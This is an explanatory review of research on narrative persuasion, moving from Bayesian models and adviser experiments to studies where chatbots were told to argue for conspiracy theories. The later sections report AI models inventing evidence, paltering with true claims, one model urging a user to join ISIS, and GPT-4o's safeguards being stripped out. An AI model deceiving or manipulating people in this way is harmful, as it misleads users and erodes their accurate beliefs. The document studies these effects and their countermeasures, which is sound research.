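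In their theory, a persuader can only propose a reading of the facts. He can't change the facts themselves or the listener's prior. A reading specifies how probable the facts would be if a claim were true and how probable if it were false. The listener already has her own reading, and she compares the two by their fit, which is the probability that a reading, together with her prior, gives to the facts she has observed. If the new reading fits at least as well as the old one, she adopts it and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

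### Deriving the limit

Once the listener has adopted the new reading, Bayes' rule gives:

new belief = prior × probability of the facts if the claim is true ÷ fit of the new reading

To raise her belief as far as possible, the persuader should make the facts very probable if the claim is true while keeping the overall fit low. But a probability cannot exceed 1, and the new reading has to fit at least as well as the old one. Therefore:

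highest possible belief = prior ÷ fit of the old reading

If the division gives 1 or more, the persuader can make the listener certain.

Suppose the prior is 10% and, on the listener's old reading, the facts had a 25% chance of turning up whether or not the claim was true. If that reading is correct, the warranted belief is still 10%. A persuader can raise her belief by telling her that the facts were certain to turn up if the claim is true and had a one in six chance if it is false. The fit of this new reading is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/6, or 0.25, the same as the old one, and in the theory the listener adopts the persuader's reading when the two tie. Her new belief is 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 40%, so her excess belief is 30 percentage points.

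If the old fit is 0.1 or less, the persuader can say that the facts were certain to occur if the claim is true and impossible if it is false. That reading has a fit of 0.1, and a listener who adopts it becomes certain that the claim is true.

This limit would not protect the sports club's treasurer. In that example, 6% of guilty treasurers and 2% of innocent ones would buy a car, delay an audit and resign, so the correct reading has a fit of only 2.4%. A storyteller could insist that every guilty treasurer would do all three things and no innocent one would. This reading is absurd, but it fits about four times as well as the correct one. A listener who judged readings only by their fit would move from the warranted 25% belief in the treasurer's guilt to certainty.

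The limit does rule out some stories as too good to be true. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, an investor called Pat thinks that 20% of managed funds are good, and that a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns in a given year while a bad one has a 25% chance. One fund had high returns last year. The fit of Pat's reading is 35%, and he puts the chance that the fund is good at 43%, below the 50% he needs to invest.

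A broker who tells Pat that high returns prove a fund is good will fail, because that reading implies that only 20% of funds have high returns, and Pat's own reading fits better. The broker does better if he concedes that 18.75% of bad funds also have high returns. His reading then fits as well as Pat's, and Pat's belief that the fund is good rises to the limit of 57%. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 33%, and no reading could have persuaded him to invest.

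Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fit and movement. If a reading implies that the facts were bound to happen, it fits perfectly but gives no reason to change one's mind. A reading that moves a belief a long way has to make the facts surprising, so it fits less well. For instance, no reading that takes Pat from 20% to 50% can have a fit above 40%.

### Why noisy records leave the most room

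The limit is loosest when the facts were improbable even under the correct reading. This is usually true of a long record that depends partly on chance, because any particular sequence of results is improbable.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed. Before seeing this record, she considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. The entrepreneur's chance of success has in fact been the same for every company, but his promoter says that something changed after the second, so only the last three count.

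| Reading | Fit | Chance that the sixth company succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of success never changed (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| It changed after the second company | 8.3% | 80% |

The false reading fits the results five times as well because the promoter chose the date of the change after seeing them. If the investor were open to any reading, he could raise her estimate to 99%.

More facts do not necessarily protect the investor. A longer record gives the promoter more points at which to claim that something changed, and makes the true explanation fit even less well. Evidence helps if she would interpret it in only one way.

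In January 2019, one analyst used a chart of Amazon's share price to recommend buying the shares, and another recommended selling them based on the same price history. The first argued that the price had reached a level at which it tends to bounce back. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the data were four times as probable under a reading of this kind as under the assumption that the price moved at random, although it is doubtful that such methods make money. The analyst had picked the level after looking at the chart, and the listener in their theory does not allow for that.

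### Private stories and rival persuaders

A persuader can change beliefs less if he must tell everyone the same story. Suppose the broker also wants to persuade Oscar, who thinks that 40% of funds are good and that 64% of all funds have high returns. Oscar will accept only a reading that makes high returns common. The most persuasive such reading is that every good fund and 40% of bad ones have high returns. If Pat hears this too, he accepts it because it fits better than his own reading, but his belief that the fund is good falls from 43% to 38%. Oscar would reject any reading that would make Pat invest, because it fits too poorly, so the broker can persuade both men only by talking to each in private.

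A chatbot talks to people one at a time, so it could do the same, though tailoring messages added little in the largest experiment on AI persuasion.

In the theory, rival persuaders push the listener towards readings under which past events were inevitable, because no other reading fits those events better. If one persuader wants the investor to back the entrepreneur and another wants her not to, she ends up at her prior of 50% and ignores a record that warrants 57%. Competition removes the excess belief but doesn't lead her to the correct reading of the record.

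Honest persuaders are also at a disadvantage in the theory. The promoter can still move the investor's belief to 99% against a rival who states the true reading, but only to 76% against one who wants the investor to hold the right belief and will use a false reading if it fits better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention random variation in temperature may be at this disadvantage.

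These results depend on a very passive listener. She never thinks of her own readings, has no view about which readings are plausible before she checks their fit, and ignores the persuader's motives. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions still hold, but more weakly, if she is more sceptical of biased persuaders or averages several readings. Experiments are needed to test whether real people behave at all like this.

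### Paid advisers and an invented company

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory with pairs of people recruited online. In each pair, an adviser and an investor saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, after year 2 and before year 9, and that the chance of success was constant under each chief executive. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the new chief executive, and a more accurate estimate gave her a better chance of a bonus.

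The adviser sent her three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance of success after it. A third of advisers gained from accurate estimates, a third from high ones and a third from low ones. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

In one of the paper's examples, the change came after year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate could say the change came after year 3 and the chance rose from 33% to 72%. His bonus depends only on the 72%, so he chooses the other two numbers to make that estimate fit the record. Many advisers did something like this. On average, those who wanted high estimates overstated the company's current prospects and understated its earlier ones, and those who wanted low estimates did the reverse.

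In one version of Barron and Fries's experiment, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the advisers knew the true numbers. Investors' estimates were off by an average of 10.2 percentage points when their adviser gained from accuracy and 15.3 points when the adviser did not. These biased advisers' own claims were off by about 14 points, compared with 1.5 for the other advisers, so investors did not fully follow the biased advice.

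Some of these investors were misled by false facts, since an adviser who knew the truth could lie about it. Another version, also with 180 pairs, comes closer to isolating over-reading. The adviser knew only the public record, and the investor knew this. Advisers still moved estimates by 4.8 points in the direction that paid them, according to *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), the registration of a later experiment. The adviser's incentives had no bearing on the company's prospects, so they should not have affected the estimates of investors who saw the same record, even if it was reasonable to listen to an adviser who might be better at reading it.

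### How much the fit matters

Barron and Fries also had investors choose between a human adviser's story and one written by a computer. The computer always gave the true current chance of success. It sometimes picked the year the chance changed and the earlier chance to best fit the record, and sometimes picked them at random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's details fitted the record than when they were random. The record and the computer's claim about the current chance were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that fit makes a story more convincing.

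Fit alone did not determine which story investors chose. In the theory, a listener always chooses the story that fits better, but Barron and Fries estimate that improving a story's fit by a tenth of the possible range made investors only 3.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. In a round where the computer told the whole truth, investors chose the human's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. This shows that they could not tell the truth from a competing story, but not that the human stories were especially persuasive.

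In another comparison, half of the investors saw the adviser's full story and half saw only his claim about the current chance of success. On average, the explanation made no difference, but its effect varied with its quality. The estimates imply that the best-fitting explanation brought investors about 0.8 points closer to the adviser's claim than no explanation did, while the worst left them about 3.1 points further away. Neither figure is precise, but a bad explanation seems to have reduced an adviser's influence more than a good one increased it.

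### Three protections that failed

Barron and Fries tested three ways to protect investors, each with 180 people, in the version where the adviser knew the truth. The table shows how each changed the average error of investors whose adviser did not gain from accuracy. Without protection, that error was 15.3 points.

| Protection | Change in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telling investors what their adviser stood to gain | −0.7 |
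| Asking investors to interpret the record before they heard from the adviser | +0.5 |
| Hiding the record from the adviser, so that he could not fit a story to it | −0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Barron and Fries had hoped that the second protection would lead investors to form a better-fitting interpretation of their own, which, according to the theory, would make it harder for the adviser to influence them.

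Investors who were told about their advisers' incentives became more sceptical, and the gap between those with optimistic advisers and those with pessimistic ones shrank. But about 30% of the stories from biased advisers were true, and investors could not tell which. Disclosure helped about 4 points more when the adviser lied than when he told the truth, and it may have made investors worse off when he was honest.

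That drawback should matter less if the adviser has no private knowledge, because an investor who ignores him then loses little. In February 2025, Barron and Fries registered an experiment with 720 people to test this case. One group would learn the adviser's incentives, and another would also get a warning that biased advisers may distort their messages. The registration lists no results. With the planned sample, the experiment has a good chance of detecting a reduction of more than half in the 4.8-point effect, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

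### Stories prepared before the facts arrive

A persuader does not need to know the facts in advance. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who offers several interpretations beforehand. The listener adopts whichever one best fits the facts once they are known.

Aina's main example is a politician before an election. Suppose a voter thinks he has a 70% chance of being the rightful winner. He tells her two stories. In one, the count is fair and gives the right result 99% of the time. In the other, officials have rigged the count, and there is a 99% chance that they will declare him the loser however people vote.

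| Declared result | Fit of the fair story | Fit of the rigged story | Her belief that he is the rightful winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He won | 70% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| He lost | 30% | 99% | 70% |

A win makes her almost certain, and a loss leaves her belief where it was. No single reading could produce both results, because if a win raises her belief, a loss must lower it. If the count was fair, a loss should have lowered her belief to about 2%.

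The politician's ability to persuade a voter whatever the result is also limited. Each story has to spread its probability over all the possible results, so one that fits a win very well fits a loss badly. With two possible results, a pair of stories can work only if one story's fit to a win and the other's fit to a loss add up to at least 100%. If the voter starts at 30%, a story that takes her to 60% can have a fit of at most 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. Two such stories add up to exactly 100%, so the politician can get her to 60% after either result. He can't get her to 90% both ways, because each story could have a fit of at most 33%, and two of those add up to less than 100%. If she starts at 50%, he can make her believe anything after either result. The limit becomes looser as the number of possible results grows.

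### True patterns and false causes

*Causal Narratives* tests persuasion that uses only true patterns in the data. In this paper, Charles and Kendall (2023) showed people small sets of data about a choice, an outcome and a third variable. In one set, these four cases were equally common:

| Choice | Third variable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Bad |
| A | Off | Good |
| B | Off | Bad |
| B | On | Good |

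The choice makes no difference, since each option leads to a good outcome half the time. But a persuader can truthfully point out that the third variable is on only after choice B, and that the outcome is always good when that variable is on. Together, these facts suggest that B switches on the third variable, which then produces the good outcome.

A listener who believes in that chain will misread the data. The third variable is on after half of the B choices, and a good outcome always follows when it is on. When it is off, one outcome in three is good across both choices combined. She therefore puts the chance of a good outcome at 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 67%, after B, and at 33% after A. A persuader could also use the same data to recommend A, because B always leads to a bad outcome when the third variable is off.

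Charles and Kendall found that both stories moved people's choices in the expected direction, though somewhat less than this calculation predicts. The story in favour of B worked even in another set of data, where A led to good outcomes more often. But recommending B without an explanation had almost as large an effect. They found that people given only the recommendation noticed the misleading pattern themselves. As in the investment experiment, adding an explanation to a recommendation had less effect than one might expect.

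When people saw two stories with opposite advice, they settled between the two. They did the same when they saw a misleading story alongside an accurate summary that recommended the best policy, so the summary only partly corrected them. This conflicts with the theory's assumption that a listener adopts one reading and drops the other. Aina shows that averaging readings produces less biased beliefs than choosing the best-fitting one, which suggests that the theory describes close to a worst case.

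People can produce a misleading story without intending to mislead. When Charles and Kendall paid people for advice that others rated as helpful, the most common advice was sound, but some people came up with the false chain themselves and acted on it. Readers rated stories of this kind as helpful more often than any other kind of advice.

### Choosing which facts to reveal

A persuader can also choose which true facts the listener sees. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Causal Persuasion*. The listener in their model knows that correlation does not prove causation, so she accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every other causal arrangement of the variables she knows about.

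In the main example, people with an MBA earn more, but the degree itself has no effect on earnings. Ability and social skills lead people both to take an MBA and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree raises pay, but she suspects that high earnings lead people to take it. The school points out that job experience also raises earnings, yet experienced people are no more likely to have an MBA. If her suspicion were right, they would be, because they earn more. The employee rejects her first explanation and concludes that the MBA raises earnings.

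Everything the school showed her was true, but she made the mistake of considering only the variables she had seen. Her employer could tell her about ability, but the degree and earnings would still go together among people of equal ability, because they differ in social skills. To correct her, he has to reveal every common cause. In general, one or two variables can be enough to establish a causal link, if suitable ones exist, while refuting a false link can take many. However, no selection of true facts can convince this listener that cause and effect are the reverse of what they really are.

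The paper reports no experiment of its own, and a more careful listener would suspect something was missing. Still, its argument may explain why a false causal story can be easier to tell than to correct, even if both sides state only facts.

### Which stories people reject

Burkovskaya and Starkov cite an experiment by the economists Ambuehl and Thysen, who found that people were very good at rejecting causal stories that the data contradicted. When people could not identify the correct story, some chose by how well each story fit the data, and others considered what would happen in the worst case. This limits a persuader whose listener can check the facts, but it offers little protection against one who fits his story to them.

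It is also hard to reconcile with Charles and Kendall's results. Their chain story contradicted the data, which clearly showed that A and B led to good outcomes equally often. Charles and Kendall had also told the story about data in which the third variable was unrelated to either the choice or the outcome, and they screened out people who followed it even then. The story still influenced the rest. These people had apparently rejected the story when the pattern it described was missing and followed it when the pattern was there, which suggests that they checked the facts it mentioned and paid less attention to those it left out.

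## Chatbots told to argue for conspiracy theories

Those experiments used invented companies and small datasets that nobody already had opinions about. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could change beliefs about real events. The researchers had 3,996 American adults discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. They call it "bunking" when the AI argues for the theory and "debunking" when it argues against it.

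### Arguing for and against the same theories

Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI summed up the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory (bunking) or against it (debunking). This made the comparison fairer than testing bunking on sceptics and debunking on believers, because those groups differ in many ways. However, the results may not apply to people with firm opinions.

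In three of the four experiments, the researchers told the AI to build the strongest case it could and argue like a confident expert, and they allowed it to invent evidence. The instructions for the two sides were otherwise identical. Participants wrote four or five messages on average, in conversations that typically took five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again.

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed almost all safeguards. The average rating before the conversation was 55. Bunking raised it by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, and the difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, bunking raised the average rating by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Neither experiment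 had a control group without a persuasive conversation, but earlier studies with this method found almost no change after a chat about something unrelated.

The standard model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, the same rate as the altered model, so its safeguards made little difference. An AI judge assessed the start of each conversation using a test from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). That paper had already reported that leading models will try to persuade people on many harmful topics. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS.

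One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with fabricated evidence, and by the end the participant was 99% confident and wanted people to stand up to those in power. Few people moved that far. In the first experiment, bunking moved 7% of participants by 40 points or more, while debunking moved 16% by at least that much.

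Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But part of the difference may come from the scale, because people who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points and those who started below 40 couldn't fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

Costello and colleagues also deliberately recruited people who were unsure, and the truth might have had a bigger advantage among people with firmer opinions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advisers that argued for the right or the wrong answer to reasoning questions. When people were 50% confident in an answer that the adviser disputed, advisers arguing for the right answer persuaded them only about 1 percentage point more often than those arguing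 for the wrong one. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confident and right were hard to mislead.

Participants did not seem to hold the misleading arguments against the AI. In the first experiment, they rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after bunking. One possible reason is that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them. Ratings in the second experiment were similar. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the AI argued for its assigned side, the debunking AI got the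 higher ratings. The paper does not explain why the pooled results differ from those of the first two experiments.

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more in either direction, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. The effect also varied by theory. Bunking and debunking left people about 39 points apart on the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, but only 18 points apart on the theory of a cover-up at the Area 51 military base.

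### Correcting the bunking AI

Before they left, participants who had talked to a bunking AI read that it might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript, including the first AI's instructions, and told to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemicals ended at 10%.

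The corrections look more successful here than in the warehouse fire experiments, but those experiments compared corrected readers with people who had never heard the false claim. The nearest equivalent here is the group that talked only to the debunking AI. In the first experiment, that group ended 12.1 points below its starting point, about 6 points lower than the people who heard the case for the theory and then the correction. In the second, the difference was almost 10 points. The case for the theory may therefore have kept affecting people's beliefs after it was corrected, as the false claim about paint and gas did.

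This comparison is rough because the two groups heard different arguments against the theory. The debunking AI made the best case it could, while the corrective AI addressed particular claims. A better control group would have heard the corrective AI's arguments without the bunking. The researchers also measured belief immediately after participants read that the AI might have misled them.

In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking AI also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking persisted afterward. This suggests the conversation did more than reverse whatever participants had heard first. But a corrective AI would have less to rebut if a bunking AI had misled people with true claims.

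### A rule that the AI must use accurate claims

The third experiment, with 818 people, tested a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues used the standard GPT-4o again, but no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". A web-searching AI from the company Perplexity then checked the claims from the first three experiments, scoring each from 0 (false) to 100 (true).

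| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, bunking | Change in belief, debunking | Accuracy of claims, bunking | Accuracy of claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Standard with truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

The constraint made the two sides' claims almost equally accurate. It reduced the effect of bunking by about 60% but barely changed the effect of debunking, which probably already depended on accurate facts. In the separate *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues found that debunking worked mainly because of facts and arguments.

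The average rise of 4.6 points includes the roughly 15% of constrained bunking conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory at all. In these conversations, the AI often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Belief must therefore have risen by an average of about 8 points in the other 85%.

Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to the AI's changing sides, but this seems to explain only part of it. Of the 7-point reduction from the standard model, about 4 points came from weaker persuasion when the AI did argue for the theory, and about 3 from conversations in which it did not.

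The 8 points may overstate how much accurate claims can increase belief in a typical conspiracy theory, because the AI probably gave up on theories that were especially hard to support with true claims. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues compared the bunking conversations in which the AI complied with debunking conversations about theories it would also have been willing to support. Bunking was still weaker by 3.1 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 6 points.

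### Misleading people with true claims

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A bunking AI could truthfully mention that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and leave the listener to connect this with the trails behind airliners. The storyteller did much the same with the treasurer's car and the delayed audit. The rise of 5 points in all the constrained conversations, or 8 in those where the AI complied, is the best available evidence of how far an AI can move people's beliefs about real events by paltering.

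It does not measure paltering alone, because 5.9% of the constrained AI's claims in favour of a theory were still clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the constraint. A conversation had about a dozen checkable claims, so on average a little under one was false, instead of about three. Even one false claim may be enough to matter, as the paint and gas example showed. But belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of constrained bunking conversations with the most accurate claims.

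In the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as in the average conversation. Invented evidence may therefore have added little. Or the accurate conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them, in which case part of the rise was reasonable.

When lying isn't forbidden, persuaders rarely rely on paltering alone. Jones and colleagues looked for paltering, meaning statements that were technically true but pointed to the wrong answer, in 3,563 conversations, some of which had human persuaders. Only 1.4% contained such misleading statements without any false ones. The odds that an AI adviser succeeded were about 50% higher in conversations with misleading statements, though the statements may not have been the cause. Coders agreed less often about what was misleading than about any other feature,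 so a person in the middle of a conversation, who has less time to study it, has little chance of noticing misleading statements.

An AI can cause harm by paltering, or misleading people with true statements, without being told to. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how an AI assistant affected people's decisions in a marketplace before and after developers trained it on human feedback. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims did similar harm. Afterwards, the loss associated with paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading talk studied.

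### False facts or over-reading

In the first two experiments, the chatbot could mislead participants by inventing evidence or by how it selected and presented true claims. A participant who had good reason to trust the chatbot might have been right to find a conspiracy theory more likely after hearing invented evidence. The truth constraint removed most of that evidence. Among conversations where the AI complied, the effect of bunking fell by about a third, so invented evidence may account for roughly that share of the effect, and the selection and presentation of mostly true claims for the rest.

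This division is tentative because it comes from comparing separate experiments, and the participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The researchers also did not register their plans for the third experiment in advance, so they describe its results as exploratory.

The remaining effect also can't all be called excess belief, because nobody calculated how much belief the evidence warranted. In the mock murder trial, students heard the same sentences in different orders, so any large difference between the groups meant that at least one group had made a mistake. The bunking and debunking groups, however, heard different facts. In the third experiment, the bunking group ended about 15.5 points above the debunking group, and since most of the claims the two groups heard were true, some difference would be reasonable.

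How large a difference would be reasonable depends on what participants could assume about the AI. The researchers assigned its side at random, so the side it took was no evidence about the theory, and an AI with the opposite instructions would have chosen different facts. A participant who knew this should have discounted the chatbot's case, but one who mistook the chatbot for a neutral expert had some reason to be impressed.

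The automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, yet participants' confidence in them averaged about 55% before they spoke to any AI. As a group, they were badly wrong. The ratings also do not show whether participants got there by hearing false claims, by reading too much into true ones, or both.

The experiments also did not vary coherence by itself. The AI could select facts, connect them in a causal story, sound confident and adapt to what a participant wrote, and any of these might have persuaded people. No group received the same claims as a plain list, so the effect of the story cannot be isolated. The fact-checker's scores do not help isolate it either, because they covered individual claims and not the links between them.

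### Models that promote conspiracies and one that mostly doesn't

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Its claims that were false |
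|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when told to argue for a conspiracy theory, openly declined in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%, so the people assigned to those conversations ended up believing the theory less. It behaved as if it were under a truth constraint that the researchers hadn't given it. The other three models moved people further than GPT-4o had, and when they argued against theories they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

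Among those three models, a larger share of false claims did not go with more persuasion. Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since they differ in much else, but an earlier experiment had a similar result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama that was told to use fabricated information, and found it no more persuasive than without that instruction. But the instruction made its claims only slightly less accurate, so this was a weak test of how much outright invention can add to persuasion.

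GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist a simple instruction to mislead. This is less reassuring when people are determined to misuse AI, since FAR.AI was able to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. A truth constraint in the instructions wouldn't stop such people either, because it works only if whoever writes the instructions wants the AI to be honest. Costello and colleagues present theirs as a proof of concept, not a robust safeguard.

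### Warning people before they talk to an AI

Knowing that an AI may be selecting its facts can also help listeners protect themselves. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that AI models can sound confident, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI tried to change participants' political views, usually by arguing against what they already thought. Without the warning, views moved towards the AI's side an average of 8.4 points out of 100. The warning cut this by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. It did not reliably lower people's trust in AI generally, and also telling them which side the AI would take had no detectable further benefit.

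This is more encouraging than the investment experiment, in which telling investors about their adviser's incentives barely reduced their errors. But Barron and Fries measured how far estimates were from the truth, while Orchinik and Rand measured only how far opinions moved. People whose opinions move less may be resisting a misleading selection of facts or ignoring a good argument.

Some evidence suggests that an honest AI can still persuade people who know what it is trying to do. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and belief in their conspiracy theories still fell by 9 points, not detectably less than usual. The ideal warning would weaken bunking but not debunking. Orchinik and Rand have not tested their warning on conspiracy theories, and they note that it may work differently on factual beliefs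 than on political attitudes.

### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each publicly. Five AI models classified which side each post took. Bunking and debunking had fairly similar effects on belief, except with GPT-5.2, but very different effects on the posts.

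After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably share a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After a chatbot argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and by 4 with Gemini, though none of these increases was statistically reliable. With GPT-5.2, the share who would post in favour fell by 21 points.

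Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking changed posts 28 times as much as bunking, but the ratio is that high in large part because GPT-5.2's conversations cancelled out much of the effect of the other models' conversations. When the researchers counted only conversations in which the AI argued for its assigned side, debunking changed posts about three times as much as bunking.

People may hold back because sharing a false story could damage their reputation. Someone who has moved from 50% to 70% confidence in a theory may still not want to share it under her own name, whereas a few doubts may stop her from posting. Consistent with this, debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when it had not lowered their belief in it. The researchers used imaginary posts because they did not want to spread conspiracy theories, so the results show what people expected to do within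 minutes of the conversation. A person who keeps a new belief to herself can still act on it, for example by refusing a vaccine.

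## Facts or stories: what makes AI conversations persuasive

The bunking experiments showed that chatbots can raise belief in conspiracy theories, but did not show whether people were responding to the facts or to the stories built from them. Researchers who have tried to isolate what makes AI conversations persuasive mostly credit facts and arguments, and have found no advantage for storytelling. Their findings are the best evidence against the idea that AI persuades through stories, but by "stories" they usually meant anecdotes, and the main study counted causal explanations as part of factual argument.

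### What a debunking conversation needs

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported two experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and an AI then argued against it. Belief fell sharply (a *d* of 0.79 in one experiment and 1.15 in the other), and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had assumed that a brief conversation could not have this effect.

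The AI might have persuaded people by seeming neutral, by listening patiently or by presenting evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by repeating the experiment and changing one feature at a time. In the first of two studies, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each had three rounds of chat with GPT-4. Their confidence in the theory averaged about 82% at the start.

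| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Ran the standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Told participants that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
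| Asked for the first rating before participants gave their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under this ban, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories about false beliefs and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of September 11. It made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

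The second study, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. The small fall after an unrelated chat suggests that part of the 3.8-point fall in the first study had nothing to do with what the AI wrote.

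Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the AI's first messages on 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Among participants in the same condition, belief fell about 5 points more for each standard deviation increase in facts and evidence, and about 3 points more for each standard deviation increase in sources and experts. Stories, metaphors and examples had no detectable link with belief change, nor did rapport or appeals to empathy.

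### Anecdotes and causal explanations

These results count against anecdotes but not against causal explanations. The "stories" in the ratings were anecdotes, analogies and illustrations. Alternative explanations, in which the AI suggests another cause for what the believer has noticed, belonged to the facts and evidence group and were tied to it slightly more closely than conflicting evidence was. The instruction to avoid evidence also banned "alternative explanations" by name, so the AI could tell a story about somebody who had once believed something false, but it was not supposed to explain what had really happened.

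One of the AI's claims about the moon landings was that a horizontal rod along the flag's top edge held it out. Costello and colleagues classify this as a specific empirical claim, but it is also a causal explanation. People who think the landings were faked often ask why the flag stood out when the Moon has no wind. The rod gives them a different cause for an anomaly they cite, much as signs of arson gave readers another cause for the warehouse fire to replace the paint and gas.

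Debunking may therefore have worked partly because the AI offered a better causal story. The study can't show how much of the effect came from evidence rather than explanation, because the AI usually supplied both or neither. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare an AI that explains what happened without citing evidence with one that lists the evidence without explaining what happened.

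The first study could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so features such as the AI's apparent neutrality may still matter somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second study with the 2024 experiments, each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change, but people with low trust still changed their beliefs by about 11 points.

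The AI also always argued against the conspiracy theory. Good evidence is usually more plentiful for an accurate account than for a false one, so an AI that defends a false account may depend more on how it arranges the facts.

### More claims, more persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities also found that facts worked best. In their experiments, which 76,977 British adults took part in, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with each position on a 100-point scale and compared it with a control group's.

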